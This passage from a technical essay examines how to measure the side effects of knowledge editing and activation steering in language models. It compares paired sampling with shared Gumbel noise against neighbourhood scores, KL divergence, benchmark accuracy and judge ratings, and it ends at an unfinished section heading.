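Every test sentence names Paris, so the noise recovered from it tends to favour Paris, and the edited model keeps "Paris" more often than it would write it in a fresh sample. The agreement formula roughly estimates how much more often, at a point where the preceding text is the same for both models. If the original model gave Paris a probability of 90% there, a survival rate of 45.4% means that the edited model gives it 41 to 43%, so the selection has little effect. If the original model gave Paris only 30%, the same survival rate means that the edited model gives it just 14 to 20%.

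Word order also matters, because MEMIT makes its main change at the last token of "Louvre" and a transformer computes each position only from the text up to that point. In "While in Paris, she visited the Louvre", the model predicts the city before it reaches "Louvre", so that change can't affect the prediction. Counting how many of the 75 sentences name the city first would show how much of the 45.4% word order explains.

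In one of the pairs that Ravfogel and colleagues print, the Louvre's founding date and founder change along with its city. It isn't clear whether the edit itself is responsible for the other two changes. MEMIT adds much the same vector at "Louvre" whatever the rest of the sentence is about, so it could have directly disturbed what the model retrieves about the founder. But the original model might also have generated a different founder if the preceding text had placed the museum in Rome.

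The koala edit's change to the text about the moth is a clearer case, because the new fact cannot justify it. Replacing an Australian forest with a New Zealand one in a text about koalas would have been consistent with the new fact.

### Gender steering

For the other test, Ravfogel and colleagues generated paired strings for 500 biographies of men with a gender-steered model. Only the preprint gives the figures:

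| Pronouns in the paired string | Share of texts |
|---|---|
| Only female | 52.2% |
| Only male | 23.2% |
| Both | 16.6% |
| None | 7.6% |

(These add up to 99.6%, which leaves two texts unaccounted for.)

The texts with both kinds of pronoun are ambiguous. Some may call the same person both "he" and "she", which would be a failure. Others may mention a second person, as a biography of a man does when it refers to a female co-author as "she". Counting pronouns the same way in the original biographies would help to tell these cases apart.

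These figures come from the preprint, which used the earlier noise rule, and that rule probably makes the steering look more effective than it was. Suppose the original model gives "he" 60%, "she" 10% and all other words together 30%, and steering changes these to 30%, 40% and 30%. If we treat the other words as a single token, an observed "he" should be replaced half the time, but the preprint's rule replaces it 62.5% of the time. The gap would be smaller where the original model already gave "he" a probability near 100%, as it often does in the middle of a man's biography.

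These results help interpret the Wikipedia comparison, where the interventions were not matched for strength. In the preprint, the Louvre edit succeeded in 60% of texts, while gender steering produced at least some female pronouns in 69% and only female ones in 52%. These success rates are roughly similar, though they measure very different things. Gender steering still disturbed unrelated text much more, so its extra side effects don't seem to result from a much higher success rate.

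Ravfogel and colleagues report that the steering also shifted the research fields in the biographies towards stereotypically female ones. This would mislead someone who steers gender to see how a model treats otherwise identical men and women, because the steered biography describes a person with a different career.

### Four kinds of change

The museum's new founder and the professor's new field are hard to classify because a text can change for several reasons at once. It helps to separate four kinds of change (some of these examples are invented):

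| Kind of change | Factual edit | Gender steering |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | The Louvre is in Rome | "She" replaces "he" |
| Entailed by the intended change | The Louvre is in Italy, with Roman surroundings | "Her students" replaces "his students" |
| Associated with it by the original model | The text turns to ancient sculpture | The research field changes |
| Unrelated | A moth moves to Switzerland | A birth year changes |

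Changes in associations are difficult to classify. Being in Rome doesn't entail owning ancient sculpture, and being a woman doesn't entail working in any particular field, so these changes are off-target by the definition used here. But the original model might have made them too if its input had contained "Rome" or "she" at the same point. If so, the intervention has exposed an existing tendency of the model without damaging anything.

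What an edit entails is hard to determine when the new fact is false. If a footballer really changes clubs, we can look up what else changed, but we have no such record for a Louvre in Rome. The edit doesn't specify whether the museum moved there or was always there. If it moved last year, its founder should stay the same. If it was always there, it could hardly have begun as a palace of the French kings, and much of its history would have to be different.

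### Ripple effects

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, work out in detail which other facts a model must add, modify or delete to reflect the world after an edit. They call this set of facts the edit's ripple effect. For example, if a model learns that Jack Depp is the son of Johnny Depp, it should also conclude that Jack is the brother of Lily-Rose Depp.

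Some edits have far larger ripple effects than others. Moving Rome from Italy to France would change many other facts, such as the country of the Colosseum and the language spoken in the city, whereas giving the musician Prince another sibling would change little outside his family. Cohen and colleagues call the number of affected facts the edit's severity, and expect it to be higher for well-known subjects. The Louvre is well known, so even a perfect edit should change quite a lot of text about it.

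Their benchmark, RippleEdits, contains about 5,000 edits with questions about facts at most two steps away from the edited one. Four of its six criteria cover what should change:

- **Logical generalisation**: facts that follow by a rule. If Prince gains a sibling, then Prince is also that person's sibling.
- **Composition with facts about the new object**: if Prince gains a sibling, that person's profession becomes a profession of one of Prince's siblings.
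- **Composition with facts about another subject**: the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records also change, because Prince founded it.
- **Aliases**: the edit should also apply to "Prince Roger Nelson".

The other two cover facts that an edit should leave unchanged. Adding a sibling for Prince should not erase his existing siblings (preservation) or change who his mother is (relation specificity).

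The Louvre's new founder and founding date look like errors by the last of these standards, because no rule lets us infer the year a museum was founded from its city, just as no rule lets us infer Prince's mother from his sibling. The standard is deliberately narrow, and someone who imagines a Louvre that had always stood in Rome could reasonably object to it. But two people can apply it and get the same answer.

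On this view, if an edit moves the Louvre from France to Italy, the distance between the original and paired strings should be zero for a sentence about moths but not for one about the Louvre. We can't tell from distance alone whether the edit worked, because a text that correctly replaces France with Italy is further from the original than one that inconsistently keeps France.

Cohen and colleagues tested three editing methods on five models and found that the methods usually changed the requested fact but often failed to update other facts that follow from it. A much simpler approach, which states the new fact in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged, scored best, so it can often produce more accurate answers about the new fact's consequences than editing does.

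Edits can also miss related facts that should change while altering nearby facts that should not. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured both errors on RippleEdits with GPT-J. MEMIT updated 58% of the facts that should have changed and altered 66% of those that should have stayed the same. It altered facts in the second group more often when their keys were close to the edited fact's key. This is only a correlation, but it is consistent with the idea that MEMIT could have directly disturbed the stored fact about the Louvre's founder.

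The rates may not carry over to a model with one edit, because Huang and colleagues' main comparison makes 839 edits in successive batches of ten, and damage can accumulate. In that comparison, they also tested a method that plans the new values for related facts together and skips edits that look risky. On GPT-J, it scored 67% for logical generalisation, against 57% for MEMIT, and 66% for relation specificity, against 42%. An edit can therefore be more consistent without doing more damage to surrounding facts.

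(The term has a second meaning in this literature. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) uses "ripple effect" for the unwanted side effects themselves, and attributes them mainly to correlations in the model's internal representations. A low ripple effect is good in that sense, but in the sense of Cohen and colleagues it may just mean that the edit was a minor one.)

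### Forcing the word into the original model

The control suggested earlier for the first switched token could also show how much of the change in a text comes from the word "Rome" and how much from the edit itself. The original model would receive the paired string up to and including the first "Rome" and continue it with the same noise. Ravfogel and colleagues do not report this experiment.

If the edit does nothing beyond producing "Rome", this control text and the paired string are identical to the end. The first difference between them must come from the edit (or from rounding). Any change in the paired string before "Rome" must also come from the edit, since a word can't affect the text before it.

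Suppose the original text says that the Louvre in Paris opened in 1793, and the models give these invented probabilities for the year:

| | 1793 | 1506 | Any other year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, after "Paris" | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| Original model, after "Rome" | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| Edited model, after "Rome" | 20% | 50% | 30% |

If we treat each column as a single token, the word "Rome" alone changes the year 1793 in 17% of control texts, while the word and the edit together change it in 67% of paired strings. The edit accounts for the difference of 50 percentage points. We couldn't measure this from a single pair, because the year might have changed in either model, so the comparison needs many texts, or many draws of the noise for one text.

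The safest measurements are how often the control text and the paired string diverge at all, and how soon they do, because later differences may only result from the first one.

The control doesn't separate what "Rome" entails from what the original model merely associates with it. Both "Italy" and "ancient sculpture" could appear in the control text, and someone still has to sort them. For facts, the RippleEdits criteria would be a reasonable way to do that.

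Some of the differences that remain after the comparison are intended effects of the edit. The phrase "the Louvre in Rome" contradicts what the original model learned, so that model may mention the Seine a few words later. A well-edited model should continue as if the Louvre were in Rome. The comparison would correctly attribute this difference to the edit, even though it is the change the edit was meant to produce. The control therefore leaves a smaller set of changes to inspect. The success of stating new facts in the prompt suggests that the control is also a fair standard of comparison, since an unchanged model that reads "Rome" often draws the right conclusions from it.

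For gender steering, the forced word would be "she". One pronoun may not be enough, because a man's name at the start of a biography makes the original model more likely to return to "he". It would be better to force a female pronoun wherever the steered text has one and use the original model to generate the remaining words.

This would help to explain the change in research fields. If the original model makes the same shift after reading "she", the stereotype was in the model before steering. A user who writes about a woman will then see the same shift without any steering, and a better steering method won't remove it.

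If the fields shift only in the steered text, the likely cause is the data used to fit MiMiC's map. The map removes every average difference between the two samples of biographies, including differences in occupation. Suppose 10% of the men and 20% of the women work in education, and one number in the representation is 1 for people in education and 0 for everyone else. Adding a constant to match the averages then raises that number by 0.1 for every man, whatever his field. If this is the cause, fitting the map on samples with the same mix of fields for men and women should remove much of the shift.

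## What ordinary specificity metrics measure and what they miss

Most papers on editing and steering report a specificity metric instead of comparing pairs of texts. A specificity metric is any score meant to show that an intervention didn't change unrelated behaviour. Some of these scores compare the probabilities of two chosen answers, and others compare whole distributions, exam results, repetitiveness or ratings of behaviour. An intervention can do well on several of them and still change many sentences.

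### The neighbourhood score

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), which introduced MEMIT's predecessor ROME, also introduced CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false facts to edit into a model. Each comes with about ten prompts on other subjects that share the original, true answer. One edit turns the American football player Percy Snow from a linebacker into a goaltender, for example, and the neighbouring prompts ask about other linebackers ("Which position does Nathan Stupar play? They play as"). The edited model passes a prompt if

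P(linebacker) > P(goaltender)

The neighbourhood score is the share of neighbourhood prompts that the edited model passes. The neighbourhood magnitude is the average of the true answer's probability minus the edit target's. Later work still uses the score, and *AlphaEdit* defines specificity the same way.

It is a sensible test for one kind of failure, where an edit spills over and the model starts calling every player a goaltender. Meng and colleagues used it in 2022 to test MEMIT and its rivals after 10,000 edits:

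| | Edits that worked | Neighbourhood score | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, unedited | 15.2% | 83.5% | 622.4 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 98.9% | 73.7% | 619.9 |
| GPT-J, MEND | 15.7% | 83.0% | 618.4 |
| GPT-J, fine-tuning | 99.4% | 46.9% | 293.9 |
| GPT-NeoX, unedited | 16.8% | 81.6% | 620.4 |
| GPT-NeoX, MEMIT | 97.2% | 70.8% | 606.4 |

(An edit "works" here if the new answer becomes likelier than the old one. MEND is a method in which a second network, trained for the purpose, computes the weight changes.)

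MEMIT lowered each model's specificity score by about ten points, which means a net one in ten neighbouring prompts went from a pass to a fail. MEND has the best score of the edited models, but only because it left the model nearly unchanged at this scale, so a specificity score is of little use without the success rate.

Those 10,000 edits were applied all at once, but adding edits one at a time also does damage. In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli applied MEMIT edits to GPT-J one after another, using 2,000 CounterFact examples, and the neighbourhood score fell continuously as the edits accumulated.

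After single edits, however, the specificity score barely falls. *Relation Also Knows* (2024) tested single MEMIT edits on GPT2-XL, the model in which Ravfogel and colleagues edited the Louvre's location, and the score dropped from 78.7% to 77.4%. Judged by this score alone, these edits seem to have almost no side effects.

The same experiment has a second score, R-Specificity, which appears to cover other facts about the edited subject. It fell from 100% to 61.3%. Neighbouring prompts can't detect this damage because they are about different subjects. If the edit were about the Louvre, they would test whether the Eiffel Tower is still in Paris, but not who founded the Louvre.

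### A pass that hides a change

The neighbourhood score can also miss changes on the very prompts it uses. Suppose an edit changes the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English, and one of the neighbouring prompts is "The native language of Montesquieu is". These are invented probabilities for the next token:

| | French | English | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.39 |
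| Edited model | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.53 |

French is still more than twenty times as likely as English, so the edited model passes. If every prompt in the test were like this one, the score would be 100% both before and after the edit.

With shared noise, however, about 15% of sampled texts change at this token, according to the agreement formula with "anything else" treated as one token. Where the original model wrote "French", the edited model writes something else a quarter of the time. Only one in twenty of those replacements is "English", the only error the score is designed to detect.

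Even the 15% may be too low, because it assumes that all the other tokens gained probability in the same proportion. If the edit instead took all 0.39 from one set of tokens and gave 0.53 to a different set, at least 54% of draws would have to change. In both cases, the neighbourhood score would be a pass and the magnitude would fall from 0.59 to 0.43, because both calculations use only the probabilities of the two answers.

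The metric can also make a small change look large. Suppose the original model assigns probability 0.21 to the true answer and 0.20 to the target, and an edit swaps the two. The prompt goes from a pass to a fail, although fewer than 2% of sampled tokens change. The score, like greedy decoding, depends on how many prompts started close to a tie.

Accuracy scores have a similar weakness. On zsRE, a question-answering dataset, Meng and colleagues defined specificity as the share of unrelated facts for which the correct answer is the model's top choice. GPT-J scored 27.0% before 10,000 MEMIT edits and 26.6% after. The original model was wrong about the other 73% of facts, so an edit could have replaced any of those answers with a different wrong one without changing the score.

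The small drop is also a net figure. The edits may have spoiled 0.4% of the answers, or spoiled 5% and corrected another 4.6%. Huang and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing answers fact by fact. Their negative ripple rate is the share of facts meant to be preserved that the original model gets right and the edited model gets wrong. For facts close to the edited one, it averaged 64.7% across five editing methods on GPT-J. This comparison is also paired, but it covers only one answer per question and only the facts that somebody thought to list.

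### Divergence and cross-entropy on ordinary text

One way to include every token is to compare the two models' whole next-token distributions. The usual measure is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler):

KL = Σ p(w) log (p(w) / q(w))

Here p and q are the two models' probabilities, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. In the Montesquieu example the divergence is 0.046. *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues, 2023) added a score of this kind to CounterFact because the neighbourhood score and magnitude depend on only two tokens.

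Li and colleagues computed the divergence on web text to decide how strongly to steer with inference-time intervention. They also reported cross-entropy, the average of −log p for the word that actually comes next:

| | Cross-entropy before | Cross-entropy after | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 2.16 | 2.48 | 0.40 |
| Alpaca | 2.56 | 2.92 | 0.61 |
| Vicuna | 2.63 | 3.36 | 1.41 |

(Alpaca and Vicuna are versions of LLaMA-7B with instruction tuning. The LLaMA-7B row comes from a run that used fewer questions, so the rows are only roughly comparable.)

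Raising e to the power of minus the cross-entropy converts it back into a typical probability. LLaMA-7B typically gave the correct next token a probability of 11.5% before steering and 8.4% after it. For Vicuna, the probability fell by about half, from 7.2% to 3.5%. Li and colleagues describe the decline for these tuned models as relatively small, which seems generous in Vicuna's case.

A lower KL divergence means a smaller change in behaviour, but a lower cross-entropy does not, because cross-entropy measures how well a model predicts the text. "Inference-Time Intervention" treats a lower value of either measure as a smaller change. In its experiments, training LLaMA-7B on truthful answers and web text lowered cross-entropy from 2.16 to 2.10, so the model had changed and its score had improved. A model could also become better at predicting some words and worse at others, and finish with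 the same cross-entropy.

The divergence measures change, but it is hard to convert into an amount of changed text. Suppose a token with a probability of 5% becomes 8,000 times less likely and the other tokens share the probability it lost. The divergence is 0.40, and about 5% of draws have to change. If two tokens with probabilities of 0.715 and 0.285 swap places instead, the divergence is also 0.40, but at least 43% of draws have to change. The divergence gives a lot of weight to events that become nearly impossible, which is useful for some purposes but has little to do with how often a reader would notice a difference.

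Reported divergences can also be on different scales. For a single MEMIT edit on GPT2-XL, Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues report values of a few millionths or less. But in one of their tests, the edit changed the gap between the two answers' probabilities by about 0.13 on average, which requires a divergence of at least 0.008. Their formula sums over the vocabulary, but they probably averaged instead. Ratios between their values are still meaningful, but the values themselves aren't comparable with Li and colleagues' 0.40.

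### Benchmark accuracy, fluency and judges

Many steering papers instead check that the model still scores well on exam-style benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues, for example, use accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, to check that their steering method for mixture-of-experts models preserves general ability.

A model can score well on benchmarks even when steering has changed it a great deal. Li and colleagues tested a steered LLaMA-7B on three benchmarks outside their training data, and it beat the original on all of them: MMLU rose from 35.7% to 40.2%, Natural Questions from 46.6% to 51.3%, and TriviaQA from 89.6% to 91.1%. The same method also raised cross-entropy on web text by 15%, a side effect that benchmark accuracy doesn't measure.

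The benchmark and web-text results are consistent because they measure different things. On Natural Questions and TriviaQA, Li and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the model gave it a higher probability than a plausible falsehood written by GPT-4. Like the neighbourhood score, this comparison is insensitive to all the other words the model might have produced.

*Non-Linear Inference Time Intervention* (2024) presents a variant of the method that works best, on one truthfulness measure, at a divergence of about 0.5, well away from zero. It therefore recommends using divergence and cross-entropy only as a sanity check, and testing generalisation on a diverse set of benchmarks. This is good advice for someone who wants a better model and doesn't mind how different it is, but bad advice for someone who needs the rest of the model to stay the same, for instance because they have already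 tested it.

Fluency scores measure text that the model generates freely. Meng and colleagues gave the edited model openings such as "The expertise of Percy Snow becomes important when" and measured how varied the continuations were, using the entropy of their two-word and three-word sequences. The entropy is zero for "baseball baseball baseball baseball" because it repeats a single word. This check revealed that the fine-tuned GPT-J in the table above, which had learned nearly all of its edits, could no longer write fluently.

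However, a fluency score doesn't measure content. After the koala edit, the generated text placed the moth in Switzerland instead of Mexico, but the English was still good. Meng and colleagues also scored how closely the generated text resembled a Wikipedia article on the new answer, but that measures whether an edit has spread through the text, which is a kind of success.

To assess content, researchers increasingly ask another language model to rate the text. Li and colleagues used two fine-tuned versions of GPT-3, one to judge whether answers were true and the other whether they were informative. In a blind check by humans, the first slightly overrated truthfulness and the second slightly underrated informativeness. A judge can rate any property that someone can describe, so this approach covers much more than the others.

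### Sixty-seven behaviours at once

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, used judged scores more extensively than the earlier steering work described here. They listed 67 behaviours that matter in an assistant, such as showing initiative, giving examples, disclosing uncertainty and detecting harmful intent. They then steered Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B along each behaviour in turn and measured the effect on all the others.

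Each steering vector was the difference between average activations on prompts that express a behaviour and on prompts that suppress it. The researchers applied each vector at five strengths, from steering away from the behaviour to steering towards it. They used 96 prompts and took four samples per prompt at each strength. The prompts included vague requests ("Book me a flight."), coding problems, angry customers and borderline-harmful questions. This produced about 128,000 texts per model, each up to 4,096 tokens. A fourth model, Gemma-4-31B, rated every text on every behaviour, mostly from 1 to 4.

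For each prompt, they fitted a line through the ratings to measure how a behaviour's score changed with steering strength, then averaged the slopes over prompts. They counted an effect only if it stayed significant after correcting for the thousands of comparisons. They also dropped vectors that did not change their target behaviour, which left 47 to 52 per model.

| | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
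|---|---|---|---|
| Significant side effects | 1,124 of 3,432 (33%) | 1,676 of 3,432 (49%) | 1,562 of 3,102 (50%) |
| Median size of these, in points | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Share larger than half a point | 7% | 23% | 22% |
| Rank correlation between two halves of the prompts | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

Steering one behaviour typically shifts 22 to 33 others. The usable range of steering strength differed between models, so the sizes of the shifts are not comparable between columns. Nearly all of these shifts occurred in text that would pass a fluency check, because the researchers limited the strength to levels at which the text didn't become repetitive or much less predictable to the unsteered model.

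Random directions moved the scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the normal strength. This agrees with Li and colleagues' test of a random vector on web text. But the random control was small, with one sample seed and six combinations. Comparing its result with 0.20 also somewhat exaggerates the difference, because 0.20 is the median of only those effects large enough to detect, roughly 0.10 or more.

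These effect sizes cover the full sweep from steering away from a behaviour to steering towards it. A user who only steers towards a behaviour from the normal model should see roughly half the change, or a little over a tenth of a point in the median case. The largest effects would still be noticeable. On Gemma-3-4B, initiative rose by 1.09 points over the full sweep of the vector for explaining policies clearly.

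About 64% of the variation in these side effects lies along a single axis, from terse answers to elaborate, proactive ones. Response length alone accounts for at most 19%. Many steering vectors apparently change how much a model says, in addition to their intended effect. But roughly half of the significant side effects stay largely unchanged when the researchers remove this axis, so it doesn't explain them.

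Steering's effects on other behaviours are often asymmetric. Steering Gemma-3-4B towards thoroughness makes it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty makes it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours that affect each other, 18 to 26% have opposite signs like this. No measure of similarity between two steering vectors can predict these opposite effects, because the similarity is the same in both directions. A vector's similarity to the refusal vector also failed to predict its effect on refusals, so low similarity is not evidence that steering is safe.

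Ong and colleagues built a better predictor from unsteered text alone. It estimates how a push at one layer will look a few layers later, then checks which behaviours that resembles. Among the tenth of side effects that it predicted to be largest, it got the direction right 68 to 78% of the time, against 50 to 58% for always guessing the commoner direction. (A plain similarity check managed 66 to 75% on the same kind of test, a difference within the margin of error, although the new method was better at ranking side effects.)

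The main weakness is the judge model. A second model from another company gave very similar ratings, but both could make the same mistakes. One of the researchers also rated 20 texts for each of 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, and agreement met the standard they had set in advance for only four behaviours. Agreement was close to perfect for empathy and for detecting harmful intent, but much worse for some others. The finding that side effects are common doesn't depend on any one behaviour, but any particular entry is weak evidence.

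Averages like these show which trait changed and in which direction, which is hard to see from paired strings. Someone who read 500 pairs from a steered model would see that most of the texts had changed, but would struggle to notice that initiative had risen by a tenth of a point overall. Averages also suit long answers, where the two texts in a pair diverge early and most of the second is then close to a fresh sample.

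However, opposite changes can cancel out in an average. If steering made half of the answers more cautious and the other half less cautious by the same amount, the average slope would be zero even though every answer had changed. The method also measures only the 67 behaviours on its list. Placing the moth in the right country is not one of them, so a model that got such facts wrong could have the same profile as one that got them right.

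The two approaches could be combined with little extra work. Ong and colleagues used the same four random seeds at every strength, then averaged over them. If the software drew its random numbers in the same order each time, texts with the same prompt and seed already form pairs, and reading them side by side could show what a half-point rise in initiative looks like.

### Whether pairing adds any information

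A sceptic could object that pairing is unnecessary because the two models' token probabilities already contain every difference between them. A paired string comes from those probabilities plus random numbers that are independent of both models, so it can't reveal anything about the two distributions that wasn't already in the probabilities.

This objection is correct and could be stronger, because pairing also assumes a particular rule for turning noise into tokens, as Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge.

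For a single number that describes how far an intervention moved a model, the sceptic's approach is also better. One can sample texts from the original model, compute each text's probability under both models, and average

max(0, 1 − q(text) / p(text))

This estimates the total variation distance between the two distributions over whole texts, which is the smallest share of texts that any pairing could change. We can also compute the share that changes when we pair texts using Gumbel noise. The chance that a text stays the same is the product of its tokens' chances of staying the same, and the share that changes is one minus the average of these products. Neither calculation requires generating text from the intervened model.

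But people rarely want only a number. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows more than 10^117 different texts of 25 tokens, so nobody can read a distribution over them, and at some point people have to look at samples. Separate samples differ mostly by chance, but the first difference between paired samples would not be there without the edit (rounding aside), so pairing lets people see changes in the probabilities as changes in text.

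Pairing can also show how an edit might have changed one particular text, such as an answer that a company has already sent to a customer. The probabilities can show, for example, that 15% of such answers would change under the edit. Given the noise rule, a pair shows one version that this particular answer might have become, and several draws show the range of possible versions.

And nobody has to decide in advance what to look for. CounterFact requires a list of facts, and Ong and colleagues' method a list of behaviours. A researcher who moves koalas to New Zealand would be unlikely to put a Mexican moth on either list. The divergence on web text doesn't need a list either, but it would only have shown that something had changed. The pair showed a moth in Switzerland. (Shared noise can also reduce the number of samples needed to compare averages, by an amount that depends on the quantity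 being compared.)

So the objection rules out the claim that paired strings measure a difference between the models that other methods can't detect. It doesn't affect the use of paired strings to identify the differences.

### What pairs miss

A set of pairs covers only the prompts that someone ran. If 500 pairs show no change, the true rate of changes among similar prompts could still be as high as 0.6%, and the result is very weak evidence about prompts of a different kind. For example, Wikipedia sentences unrelated to the Louvre can't show what happens when a conversation mentions the Louvre and then changes topic.

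That turns out to be a weak spot for edited models. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues put the edited fact in front of each neighbouring prompt, as in "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is". They call the resulting test CounterFact+. These are the neighbourhood scores for GPT2-XL with one edit at a time:

| | Ordinary prompts | Edited fact in front |
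|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.78 | 0.52 |
| MEMIT | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| ROME | 0.76 | 0.14 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 0.71 | 0.38 |

The unedited model also does worse with the extra sentence, because it tends to repeat a word it has just read. But MEMIT, which seemed to do little damage on ordinary prompts, now scores 20 points below the unedited model, and plain fine-tuning now ranks first among the three methods instead of last. In a smaller model that ROME had edited to place the Louvre in Rome, mentioning the museum led the model to complete "Obama was born in" with "Rome".

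This fits MEMIT's design, because the vector that the edit adds at "Louvre" is available to later positions, whatever the sentence is about. The Wikipedia test of MEMIT almost never triggers that mechanism, so its distances probably understate the side effects for users who do talk about museums. Paired strings would reveal the problem if run on prompts about museums. They would also reveal any side effects on dangerous requests, which half-sentences from an encyclopedia don't include, and on long answers, which 25 tokens can't represent.

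Pairs can also miss changes that are too small to switch a token. Suppose an intervention doubles the chance of a slur at some point in a reply, from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. With 500 pairs, there is about a 5% chance of seeing one text where the slur appears because of the intervention. A company producing a million such replies a day would produce about a hundred extra slurs a day. The divergence would be about 0.00003, which is too small to reveal the change. To find it, someone would have to suspect that specific word and compare the two models' probabilities for it.

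Finally, a difference isn't necessarily harmful. Edit distance doesn't distinguish a corrected birth date from a newly invented one. The neighbourhood score, though crude, is better here because it has a right answer. Ong and colleagues' ratings show the direction of a change but not whether it is good, since more initiative may be welcome in a coding assistant and annoying in a search engine.

The remedy is to have a person or a judge model rate the pairs. The rater could see both texts in random order, without knowing which came from the original model, and mark which one is more accurate or more useful. Identical pairs need no rating, so an edit like MEMIT's would leave few pairs to rate. Reaching a conclusion would still take a fair number of changed pairs. If raters preferred the original text in 60 of 100 pairs and the new text in 40, the result would fall just short of the usual threshold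 for statistical significance.

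## Other ways of sharing the noise and whether they change the result

Ravfogel and colleagues assume Gumbel-max sampling, which is one of several correct rules for turning random numbers into tokens. Using a different rule would change some of the earlier results, including the edit distances, but not others.

### Inverse-CDF sampling

The textbook way to draw a token, inverse-CDF sampling, needs only one random number. We lay the tokens end to end on a line from 0 to 1, giving each a length equal to its probability, then draw a uniform random number and take the token it lands on. The CDF, or cumulative distribution function, is the running total of the probabilities. To pair two models, we use the same number for both.

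For the intervention that changes three tokens' probabilities from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the share of draws that differ depends on the order of the tokens on the line. If the order is 1, 2, 3, the models differ only when the number falls between 0.5 and 0.6, where token 1 becomes token 2, so 10% of draws differ. If the order is 1, 3, 2, token 1 becomes token 3 between 0.5 and 0.6, and token 3 becomes token 2 between 0.6 and 0.7, so 20% of draws differ. The models are the same in both cases, and only the arbitrary numbering of the vocabulary has changed.

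| Rule | Draws that differ | Token 1 replaced | Token 2 replaced | Token 3 replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-max | 10.9% | 17% | never | 9% |
| Inverse-CDF, order 1, 2, 3 | 10% | 17% | never | never |
| Inverse-CDF, order 1, 3, 2 | 20% | 17% | never | always |

Suppose the original text contains token 3. Depending on the rule for sharing the noise, the intervention would not have changed that token, probably would not have changed it, or certainly would have.

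No experiment on the models' texts can show which answer is right. Every rule in the table gives both models exactly the correct probabilities, so each model's texts have the same distribution under every rule, and collecting more texts doesn't help. Statisticians call this non-identifiability. The headache trial has the same problem, because two very different accounts of what aspirin does fit the same recovery rates.

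With a real vocabulary, the order of the tokens can matter far more than in this example. Suppose an intervention moves 1% of the probability from the first token on the line to the last, with eight tokens between them, each with a probability above 1%. All nine boundaries between tokens shift by 1%, so 9% of draws differ, although only 1% need to. With Gumbel noise, at most 2% would differ, whatever the order.

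### The case for Gumbel noise

Oberst and Sontag proposed a condition that a sensible rule should meet, which they called counterfactual stability. Write p for the original probabilities and q for the new ones. If the original model produced token i, the intervened model should not produce token j instead when

q(i)/p(i) ≥ q(j)/p(j)

They proved that under Gumbel-max sampling, a token can only lose its place to one whose probability rose by a larger factor.

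Inverse-CDF sampling can violate it badly. Suppose an intervention changes four tokens' probabilities from 0.4, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4. The second token becomes more likely and the third less likely. But the first token's segment shrinks and shifts the others, so every random number that used to select the second token now selects the third. Gumbel noise would keep the second token 86% of the time and otherwise replace it with the fourth, whose probability quadrupled.

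When there are only two possible tokens, stability fully determines the result. If the probability of "yes" rises from 50% to 60%, stability means that no "yes" can become a "no", so exactly a fifth of the "no" answers must become "yes". The corresponding assumption about aspirin is that it never prolongs a headache. If half of each group in a trial recovers, this assumption implies that a patient who recovered after taking aspirin would also have recovered without it.

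With three tokens, stability no longer determines a unique pairing. All three rows of the table above satisfy it for that intervention, including the one that always replaces token 3, which is allowed because token 3's probability stayed the same while token 2's rose. Stability rules out some strange pairings, but Gumbel noise isn't the only method that satisfies it.

Ravfogel and colleagues add a second argument, which does single out Gumbel noise. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone modelled a person as adding random noise to a fixed value for each option and choosing the option with the highest total. Thurstone used normally distributed noise. With more than two options and independent, identically distributed noise, the choices follow the softmax formula only if the noise is Gumbel. The proof relies on a 1977 theorem by John Yellott.

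The theorem applies only to rules of the form "add independent noise to each logit and take the largest", and it doesn't establish that a language model's sampler should have that form. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge this and justify their choice mainly by precedent, because researchers have long used Thurstone's model to study decisions. They also note that Lorberbom and colleagues in 2021 and Haugh and Singal in 2023 later found other rules that satisfy stability.

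According to *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Haugh and Singal also argue that whether stability is appropriate depends on the application, and that it can permit some of the counterfactuals it was meant to exclude. The always-replaced token 3 looks like an example of this.

Cutoffs also weaken the guarantee. Suppose the sampler keeps only the top two tokens, and the probabilities of three tokens change from 0.50, 0.26 and 0.24 to 0.36, 0.30 and 0.34. The second token has become more likely, but it now ranks third, so the sampler must replace it wherever it was originally chosen. Sometimes the replacement is the first token, which has become less likely.

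A more mundane reason to prefer Gumbel noise is that some software uses it. Corvelo Benz and colleagues point out that the default sampler in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, implements Gumbel-max sampling. For a text sampled with it, the rule describes how the text was made, so there is a definite answer to what the same program would have written with the edited weights. This helps less when the software that produced the text is unknown. It also doesn't make the rule a better way to measure an edit's side effects, since the result shouldn't depend on which library the user had installed.

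### How much the choice of rule matters in practice

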